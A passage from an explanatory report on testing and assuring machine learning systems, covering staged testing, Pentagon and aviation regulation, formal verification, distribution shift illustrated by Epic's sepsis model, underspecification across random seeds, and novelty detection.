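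These reviews could stop a company from rushing a research prototype into a product. But a level doesn't include error rates, so a hospital that learned only that a program had reached level 6 would not know how many tumours it misses, or in which patients. AMLAS is more useful for finding this out because it ties the evidence to a particular hazard in a particular setting. A company could use both by requiring AMLAS evidence at its later reviews.

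### Models without a fixed operating domain

SMIRK's team could do all this because they had decided where it would operate, a decision the developer of a general-purpose language model usually has not made. People may use the same model to write a short story, where a wrong number is harmless, or to check the dose of a medicine, where it is dangerous. Until someone chooses a use, the developer cannot determine which errors are hazards, how many are tolerable, or which conditions to measure separately. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and did not try to cover large language models.

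Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that a general-purpose model has too many applications to evaluate its risks without a defined domain. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use, describing the application, the people involved, the ways harm could occur, the groups that might be harmed, and the assets at stake.

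This makes the problem manageable, but a developer who assesses ten uses has little basis for predicting what will happen in an eleventh, and customers will find an eleventh unless something prevents them. Khlaaf also left open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, whereas SMIRK's measurements provided such estimates.

A more radical objection is that a general-purpose model has no specification to test it against. Testers can look for known problems, such as giving instructions for making weapons. But if nobody has stated what the model must do and where people must not use it, no result counts as a pass or a fail, and calling the model safe has no clear meaning. All learned models have this problem to some degree. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists specifiability among seven main challenges in certifying them for aircraft, trains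 and cars.

I think the objection is right about confidence and wrong if it means that testing achieves nothing.

Without a written specification, a model's user has no prediction of its behaviour to rely on, just as a climber has no good reason to trust an unlabelled rope, however strong it is. Writing a specification does not change how the model behaves, and tests can expose faults for the developer to repair even without one.

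Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, propose a way to predict a model's performance without listing every use in advance. They aim to measure its abilities on the same scale as the demands of tasks, so that an employer can predict how it will do on a task nobody has tested. They compare a model to a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85 percent of past jumps is of little help in predicting the next one, because the bars may have been low. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three. They argue that a weaker model with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people can plan around the failures they expect.

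To build the scale, they used two language models to rate about 19,500 benchmark questions for how much each one demands of abilities such as memory and social understanding, from 0 to 5. A statistical model then estimates an AI system's level in each ability from the questions it got right and wrong. For a question that needs only one ability, the formula is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + c − d))

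Here c is the system's ability, d is the demand of the question and α is a constant. If α is 0, a system whose ability is one point above the demand has a 73 percent chance of success, and one a point below has a 27 percent chance. For questions that need several abilities, the model gives extra weight to the weakest.

The other half of the method is less complete. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work, because asking them to rate the difficulty of every task would have taken too long. Without difficulty ratings, the resulting scores can rank AI systems for a task but cannot show whether any of them is good enough. The test questions were also mostly easy, with few at level 4 on any ability and none at level 5, so the profiles are least informative about the most demanding work.

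Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose which tasks to try first, not as a substitute for a pilot. An employer who picks a task this way would still have to define its operating domain, decide which errors matter, and measure how often they occur.

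## Testing in stages, from held-out data to trial operation

SMIRK passed its tests, but they all took place in a simulator. A carmaker that wanted to sell such a brake would have to test it in several more stages, each closer to ordinary driving. Early tests are cheap and repeatable, and nobody gets hurt when the model fails one. Later tests include conditions missing from a set of images, such as worn brakes and distracted drivers, but they cost more and cover fewer cases. Engineers therefore try to find each fault at the earliest stage that can reveal it.

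### Tests on recorded data

The first test uses held-out data, which the developers set aside before training. A model that does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones has memorised details that do not carry over to new data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises the Pentagon's test teams, gives the usual share as 10 to 30 percent of the data. An outside team can hold part of the held-out data so that the developers never have access to it.

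Developers also need to check their progress during training, and many use cross-validation. For example, they might split 1,000 mammograms into five groups of 200, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used once for testing. The final test set has to stay out of this process, because a team that keeps adjusting its model until the final score rises is fitting the model to that test set.

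Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data and share its peculiarities. If every scan came from one make of scanner, a model that works only with that make would still score well. Testing on data from other hospitals can expose this. A program that finds 95 percent of tumours at the hospital that supplied its training data and 80 percent at another must be sensitive to something that differs between them, but you can't tell from the scores alone whether that is the scanners, the patients or the labelling, or predict the result at a third hospital.

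Test data can also be too different from the training data. The Department of Defense warns that a model may fail on very unfamiliar data without teaching the testers much. Researchers are still working out how to measure the right degree of difference.

Testers also look for inputs that make the model fail. In conventional engineering, they can often test a few well-chosen points and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. An aircraft that handles well at 10,000 and 20,000 feet will probably handle well at 15,000. Engineers can use physics to predict where behaviour will change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense points out that most learned models have no comparable theory, so serious failures can occur between the tested points, and the usual methods make a model look more predictable than it is.

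It therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst case, a search program tries an input, uses the result to choose a harder one, and continues until the model fails. This finds faults efficiently but doesn't estimate how often they will occur in use. Some failing inputs may never arise unless an attacker creates them.

### When no rule defines the correct output

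Every test so far compares the model's output with a correct answer. A person can supply that answer for a photograph of a road by marking the pedestrians, but a program that sorts customers into similar groups or summarises a report has no single correct output. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever tells them the right answer.

Sometimes the only difficulty is precision. Training involves randomness, so two runs of the same code can give slightly different numbers, and testers accept any result within a set range. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which up to a quarter of the automatic checks in deep learning libraries accepted approximate results in this way.

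When testers have no correct answer to compare against, they can check how outputs relate to each other. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Replacing a word with a synonym, for example, should not turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. In differential testing, they give the same input to two models and investigate any disagreement. Both methods can find faults cheaply, but metamorphic testing can miss errors that a model makes consistently, and differential testing can miss errors shared by two models that learned from similar data. Testers can also pay experts to work out the correct answer for a small sample.

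Testers of language models must also decide whether to score the reasoning, because these models often produce a chain of reasoning as well as an answer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. They count it as a success when a model detects that a conclusion lacks support and refers the question to a person. A tester who scored only the final answers would report a different failure rate for the same model.

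Even when the correct answer is clear, testers can reward the wrong thing. The Department of Defense imagines a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons, under a contract that rewards the developer for detecting attacks. The developer will then penalise missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms may rise until the detector is useless in the field, though it would still pass its test. The developer cannot fix this alone, because only commanders can decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed attack.

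### From single inputs to a working system

In tests on recorded data, the model's output has no effect on the next input, but in a moving car, braking changes what the camera records a moment later. A scenario test therefore specifies a whole situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and checks whether the car stops in time. It can expose late reactions and sequences of individually reasonable decisions that end badly, but it covers only situations that somebody thought to write down or that a program generated from them.

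Simulation lets a team run thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed exploring these cases by simulation and then running selected extreme ones in the real world to confirm that the results match. This is difficult to confirm for a learned model, which may react to details that people ignore, such as an unrealistic texture or a small error in the timing of a sensor. The Department of Defense expects that simulators it has already approved for conventional systems will probably need new approval for AI, and reports that current simulations are not ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. Testers also have the fewest real results to check a simulator against in the dangerous situations where they need it most.

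The next step is to connect the model to real equipment. The Department of Defense suggests doing this gradually:

1. Run the model inside a fully digital simulation of the system.
2. Replace parts of the simulation with real hardware.
3. Move to a prototype.
4. Move to a version close to the one that will enter production.

Adding a little at each stage makes it easier to tell which addition caused a problem. These tests can uncover slow processors, overheating and the effect of a dirty camera lens.

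They can also uncover failures that no test of a single part would find. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that leads a technician to follow an outdated procedure, though no part appears to have failed on its own. A search tool retrieves the procedure, and a language model presents it as current.

### Trials in real use

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a system receives live inputs and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. A hospital could run the mammogram program this way for six months on scans from its actual patients, while its radiologists work as before. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), some developers of self-driving cars record data selectively, when the software and the human driver disagree. This leaves less data for people to sort through. Developers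 of language models can do something similar to silent running by replaying real conversations to a new model.

Reviewing only the cases where the person and the software disagree is convenient, but it leaves out those where both make the same mistake. If the radiologist and the program miss the same tumour, the hospital will learn of it only from a later diagnosis. Silent running also provides little evidence about what would happen if the software were in control. If the software would have braked when the driver did not, the recording cannot show whether the car behind would have stopped in time. And because users never see the system's advice, nobody learns how they would respond to it.

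Supervised trial use supplies that missing evidence. The radiologists now receive the program's warnings and can overrule them, so the hospital can find out whether they understand the warnings, ignore them or trust them too much. Any failure rate from this trial measures the program and the radiologist working together, so it no longer applies if the hospital later lets the program work alone. People may also check the output more carefully during a trial than after five years of routine use.

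In a staged release, the developer first makes the system available to a few users or sites, then expands its use as evidence accumulates. This is the most realistic test, but failures can harm real people. Starting small limits how many are harmed, provided someone is monitoring the system and can withdraw it quickly. It is less useful for catching rare failures, since a first stage of 200 patients will probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 patients.

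Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), Porter, McAnally and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed treating such systems like medical residents. Under the proposal, developers train the system in all its skills, but testers at first certify only the least risky one, for use under supervision. While doing that job, the system records what it would have done with its riskier skills. For example, a drone might map an area while recording which vehicles it would have identified as hostile. If the records are good, testers certify the next skill and gradually reduce supervision.

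The proposal would provide evidence from realistic conditions about skills that nobody has yet risked using. As with silent running, however, the records would contain decisions but not their consequences. The comparison with residents is also imperfect. A surgeon who supervises a resident through simple operations learns something about the resident's general judgement, whereas a learned model can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one. Success at mapping would therefore be weak evidence of skill at identifying targets, which testers would have to judge mainly from the records.

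### How the Pentagon organises its tests

The US military divides testing into two kinds. Developmental testing, which runs throughout design, checks whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative military users can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. A radar might detect aircraft at the specified range in developmental testing and still fail operational testing because its crew cannot interpret the display under pressure.

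The Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing of aircraft separate. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. An aircraft that has passed both can enter service.

The National Academies committee that studied the Air Force in 2023 concluded that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for AI. The committee was certain that a fielded model would encounter conditions absent from its training data. Engineers would then have to retrain and retest it, so testing would have to continue after the system entered service. Aircraft would also need equipment to record sensor data and send it back for retraining, but sending data is hard for units in a conflict with poor communications.

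The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, acquiring or sustaining AI. In the few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, the military had added AI to larger programmes already in service, outside the usual acquisition process. One speaker told the committee that testers were "not classically trained to do this".

The 2025 guidebook offers a fuller process for the whole military. Its main change is to involve government testers before there is a complete system to test:

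- **Early development.** The contractor's data scientists gather data and train prototypes. Government testers check whether the data covers the mission and whether the training score rewards what commanders need.
- **Detailed design.** The developers test the model alone and then as part of the growing system, and government testers evaluate it independently.
- **Readiness review.** Before operational testing, officials examine all the results so far. They look for behaviour that nobody expected and for large changes in performance after small changes in conditions. If harmful or unexplained behaviour has occurred, the team must describe how it will prevent, detect and stop it during the next tests. A safety evaluator must also clear the system before service members take part.
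- **Operational testing.** Service members use the system under realistic conditions. Testers should judge the training on typical users and not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.
- **Fielding.** Senior officials review the evidence again. The service can then introduce the system in phases, with performance thresholds that trigger intervention, and it keeps a test team in place afterwards.

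Much of this testing depends on the contract. The Department of Defense notes that standard clauses on data and software may not cover the training data or the model itself. Without access to the training data, a government tester cannot be sure that the model wasn't trained on the test examples.

The guidebook is advice, and it does not compare programmes that followed it with those that did not. It also has gaps. When the Department published it, there was no official procedure for validating a learned model and no ready-made measure of the unexpected behaviour that can arise when components interact.

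### Where proof can replace testing

Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program meets its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot do. Such proofs are rarely possible for learned models, so engineers mostly have to test them instead. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems explained that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody knows how to define "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixels.

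One property that engineers can state exactly is resistance to small changes. Suppose a network gives each possible label c a score f_c(x) for an image x, and the correct label is y. The network is robust around x if

f_y(x′) > f_c(x′) for every other label c and every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This means that no change to the image smaller than ε can alter the answer. A proof of this covers all the altered images, which are more than a tester could try.

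A simple method of proof tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. For example, a neuron might compute 2a − b and output zero if the result is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The prover passes this range to the next layer and continues to the last one. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for anything else, the proof is complete.

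An exact proof becomes harder when a neuron's range includes both positive and negative values. If b lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2a − b lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the neuron may or may not be active. The proof may have to consider both possibilities for each such neuron, and 50 of them give about a million billion combinations. Efficient methods eliminate most of these, but the work still tends to grow quickly with the size of the network.

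Proof has therefore been most useful for small networks with a few outputs that engineers can identify as dangerous. The Department of Defense gives the example of Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Tools have improved since, but the Department described networks of that size as orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Like DeepCert's proofs about fog, a proof of robustness also covers only particular images, so it does not show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

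Engineers can reduce their dependence on the learned model by pairing it with a simpler controller whose behaviour they understand better. A monitor continually checks whether the model is reliable and switches to the simpler controller if it isn't. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, can prevent some of the worst failures, but the team must also test that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the switch happens in time, and that the simpler controller can handle the situations in which it takes over.

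### What developers do and what regulators ask for

Developers' code gives some indication of which tests they run. Openja and colleagues read the test code of 11 open-source machine learning systems, including software for self-driving cars, voice recognition and recommendations. They identified 15 categories of testing strategy, 13 types of test and 17 properties that developers tested for. Developers frequently tested only 20 to 30 percent of those properties, among them correctness, consistency and efficiency. Tests of bias and fairness accounted for 6 percent in recommendation systems and 3.9 percent in computer vision. Tests of security and privacy accounted for 2 percent in computer vision and 0.5 percent in language systems.

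Much of the testing in the study took place while developers were preparing data and training models. The study mainly provides evidence that this early testing is uneven and that teams check very different things. It does not show that developers skip the later stages, because a hospital pilot or a road trial would leave little trace in a project's test code. Eleven open-source projects are also a poor guide to what an aircraft manufacturer does.

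Some organisations may not know which of their systems need special tests. Porter and colleagues recount that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None reported that they did, although the center's own count was several hundred. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that budgets or politics may have influenced the response.

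Formal requirements are strongest for autonomous weapons, where the Pentagon's directive requires both developmental and operational testing. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety-related systems of production vehicles. It describes a framework for the whole life of the system, including data quality, verification and validation, and the evidence for a safety argument. The specification is voluntary for carmakers, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

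Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for AI. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the agency was still moving towards such requirements.

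In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that month, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it has in mind, including verification and validation, robustness tests, and monitoring in service. It said regulators should ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. For example, if someone independently checks every output of an AI tool, the tool may not need formal qualification. The paper does not prescribe a fixed sequence of stages, so an applicant would have to justify its own.

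The industry's technical standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish its guidelines for developing and assuring learned components in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

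## First premise: the tests resemble the field

A test result is direct evidence about the cases in the test. To use it to predict how the model will perform in the field, testers must assume that their cases are a fair sample of those in the field, with the same kinds of case in the same proportions. The result supports the prediction only to the extent that this is true.

As with the partly hidden pedestrians, a change in proportions alone can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the developer of the mammogram program tests it at a hospital where most patients arrive with symptoms, so most of their tumours are large. A clinic that screens women without symptoms then buys the program. Screening catches the disease earlier, so most of the tumours there are small and harder to find.

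| Tumour size | Miss rate | Share of tumours in the test | Share of tumours at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2% | 70% | 20% |
| Small | 12% | 30% | 80% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **5%** | **10%** |

The program is exactly as good at finding each kind of tumour as before, yet its overall miss rate has doubled. In symbols,

field error rate = Σ q_k × e_k

where e_k is the model's error rate in condition k and q_k is the share of field cases in that condition. A developer who reported only the 5 percent would have misled the clinic. If the developer had reported both miss rates, the clinic could have worked out the 10 percent for itself.

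A test can therefore have a different mix of cases from the field and still support a good prediction. But the clinic needs to know its own mix, and the miss rate for each kind of tumour has to be the same there as in the test. The calculation also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

### Why field data differs

The National Academies committee gave three causes of distribution shift.

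The first is a gap in coverage, where the system enters part of its operating domain that the training data barely included. For example, a model trained on photographs of stop signs in ordinary conditions would have trouble with signs in harsh weather. Some of these gaps come from habits of data collection. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports committee member Thomas Dietterich's complaint that training data is often a by-product of ordinary business, with little connection to where the system will operate.

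Simulation is another cause, since a simulated scene never matches a real one exactly. SMIRK was trained and tested in a simulator, so its detection rate is evidence about simulated pedestrians. The rate might be very different with a real camera on a real road.

Finally, rare cases can become common, as small tumours did at the clinic. Training lowers the average error, so it tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases if that improves accuracy on common ones by more. The committee's example is a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats mostly military veterans or people from rural areas.

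#### Collecting data by scenario

The committee's main reply is the scenario catalogue described earlier. It deals well with rare cases that become common, because the developer has already measured the error rate in each scenario and only the scenarios' frequencies change. It also exposes gaps in coverage, though only for scenarios in the catalogue.

The automated search for failures described earlier can also work on whole scenarios. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes AdvSim, a program that takes a recorded traffic scene and alters the paths of other vehicles to make the self-driving software do as badly as possible. In simulation, the altered scenes increased collisions by 376 percent. After the researchers retrained the software on both the original and altered scenes, it collided in 17.7 percent of cases, an improvement but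 still far from safe. Dietterich did not know how much further rounds of retraining would help.

Like the deliberately difficult verification data in AMLAS, these tests overstate the failure rate in normal use unless testers weight the results. The weight for each failure is:

weight = (probability of the situation in normal operation) / (probability of the situation in the tests)

If a situation makes up one in 1,000 real cases but one in 10 test cases, each failure in it counts as a hundredth of a failure in the estimate of the real failure rate. In Dietterich's runway-detection example, 57.2 percent of the test cases were failures, but the estimated failure rate in normal operation was 0.58 percent, close to the 0.6 percent given by ordinary random sampling.

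The correction depends on a good model of normal operation. An engineer who misjudges how often aircraft approach a runway in haze will give haze the wrong weight, however many hazy approaches the tests include. Scenario-based testing makes the first premise easier to satisfy because the tests no longer have to match the field's proportions, but someone still has to find out what those proportions are.

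#### Narrowing the operating domain

Engineers can also make the field more like the tests by restricting the conditions in which a system operates. Frueh reports that George Pappas, the committee's chair, said at the committee's webinar that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to achieve the safety they want, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

Such a limit can be hard to enforce, as it would be for SMIRK in a real car. The committee considered a driver assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish whether the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog takes a camera and probably another learned model, which will make its own errors. To train that model, engineers would need examples of all the ways the car could leave its domain, and they would have to balance missed detections against false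 alarms.

Narrowing the domain therefore works best when the limit is easy to check. A hospital could restrict the mammogram program to the makes of scanner used in the developer's tests, and staff could enforce this by reading the scanner's label. A limit such as "no fog" is harder to check, so it does much less to make the field resemble the tests. Every restriction also makes the product less useful, which gives its seller a reason to set loose limits.

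### A sepsis model meets new hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

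Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The AUROC was only 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model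 identified just 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

Much of the gap came from a disagreement about what to predict, rather than from unfamiliar patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

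Epic's tests differed from field use in their timing as well as their labels, since a prediction is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. A later evaluation covered 77,000 adults at the same hospital system. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from every stage of the stay. A hospital that saw only this figure could easily buy a model that mostly flags patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

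A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the Epic sepsis model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Its AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A meta-analysis reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026) found an average of 0.65, again below Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the research concerned its first-generation models.

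#### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used many small decision trees instead of a weighted sum of risk factors, and it adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital could also adjust the model using records of its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, which this time was roughly right, though too low for two sites. But Epic had changed the algorithm, the definition and the local training together, and all four health systems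 had adjusted the model, so the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

The new model still needed checking at each site. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold. Even at the right threshold, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers scores unreliable at that point. This removed 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

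#### Validation at each site

A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the model on its own patients before doctors rely on it. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own patient visits, then ran it silently for nearly six months in 2024. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) analysed the 198,494 visits in that trial.

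The AUROC for the same scores and patients varied with the definition of sepsis the researchers used. It was 0.89 under the definition used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other official definitions.

The AUROC of 0.89 also depended on which patients the evaluation included. About 68 percent of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. A model can raise its AUROC by giving these patients low scores, which is fairly easy. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was only 0.75. The model would therefore perform worse on a hospital ward than the overall figure suggests.

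Site validation does more than any other remedy to make the tests resemble the field, because the test cases come from the place where the model will be used. It can also be the first step in repairing a model. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC fell to 0.60 in a test on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised its AUROC to 0.75.

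The result applies only to that site and to the definition of success its staff chose, and it can go out of date. A small hospital may also have too few patients for a useful test, let alone the 250,000 visits that Mass General Brigham used for training. Local testing also helps only if hospitals do it, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model.

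### Models with equal scores that behave differently

The error rates discussed so far each describe one trained model. But if a developer trains a model twice on the same data, the two versions may get the same test score and still behave differently in the field. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this underspecification, because the training data and the test together do not determine which of many models that score equally well the developer gets.

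They illustrated the idea with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Suppose the data shows a growth rate of 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 and D = 10, but it fits β = 0.7 and D = 2 equally well. The first pair predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5 percent. More data from the first few weeks would not help much, because both pairs predict almost the same early growth.

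Neural networks have far more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so they can fit the same data in many more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' initial values. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

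| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The fall in average accuracy is ordinary distribution shift, which affects all the networks. The last column shows underspecification. The networks had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was only weakly related to accuracy on distorted ones, so a developer could not have used it to pick the networks that handled distortion best. The effect was much smaller for ObjectNet, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the kind of shift.

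Medical models had the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on each familiar type of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one.

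Underspecification matters because the field never matches the test exactly. If it did, all the versions would do equally well there. Underspecification makes the effect of a mismatch harder to predict. It also means that a developer who retrains a model cannot assume the new version has the old one's strengths, even if its test score is the same.

#### What researchers have found since

Larger models and more data have reduced the problem in some cases without removing it. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model built on a language model, using six different random seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. A developer who followed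 the usual practice of choosing the version with the best held-out score would have released the one that did worst on Common Voice.

A model with four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.06 points on familiar data and 2.66 on Common Voice, although Ginjala and colleagues trained only three versions of it. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect on most of their measures of fairness between groups of speakers, but training for longer on the same data did not. These results cover one family of models and only English speech, so the figures may not carry over to other systems.

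*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another once they allow for variation between random seeds. If a hospital chooses between two products because of a small difference in accuracy, that difference may be due to chance in how the models were trained.

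#### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing directly for the behaviour a model needs in the field, using methods described earlier: reporting results separately for each group, testing on data from a new source, and making small changes to an input that should not alter the output. A developer could train several versions of a model, run these tests on each, and release the one that does best.

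Such tests find problems. Bellibatlu and colleagues built a set of them for medical models and used it to test a model with data on 99,492 hospital visits by people with diabetes. The model's predictions hardly changed when the same information was formatted differently. But its AUROC differed by 0.262 between patient groups, and moving the decision threshold changed the decision for up to 49 percent of patients. They did not follow the model into use, so the study does not show how many failures in the field such tests would have prevented.

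The main limitation of stress tests is that success on one may not reliably predict success on another. Among D'Amour's 50 networks, accuracy on one kind of distortion did not clearly correlate with accuracy on the next. A car that passes a test in fog still needs a separate test in snow. Stress tests can therefore make testing resemble the field for shifts the developer has anticipated, one at a time, but they provide little reassurance about shifts the developer has not anticipated.

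### New things inside the operating domain

Some shifts cannot be anticipated, because in the open worlds described earlier a system meets new things even inside its operating domain. Reweighting the test results cannot correct for a condition that was never tested. The usual safeguard is a novelty detector, such as SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar images.

Many novelty detectors rely on the internal features of a network trained for another task. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector checks whether a new image's numbers are far from those of the training images. This limits the detector because the network learns only the features it needs for its task. For example, telling cats from trucks does not require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

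Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* by training a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A detector based on these features had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture only about 54 percent of the time.

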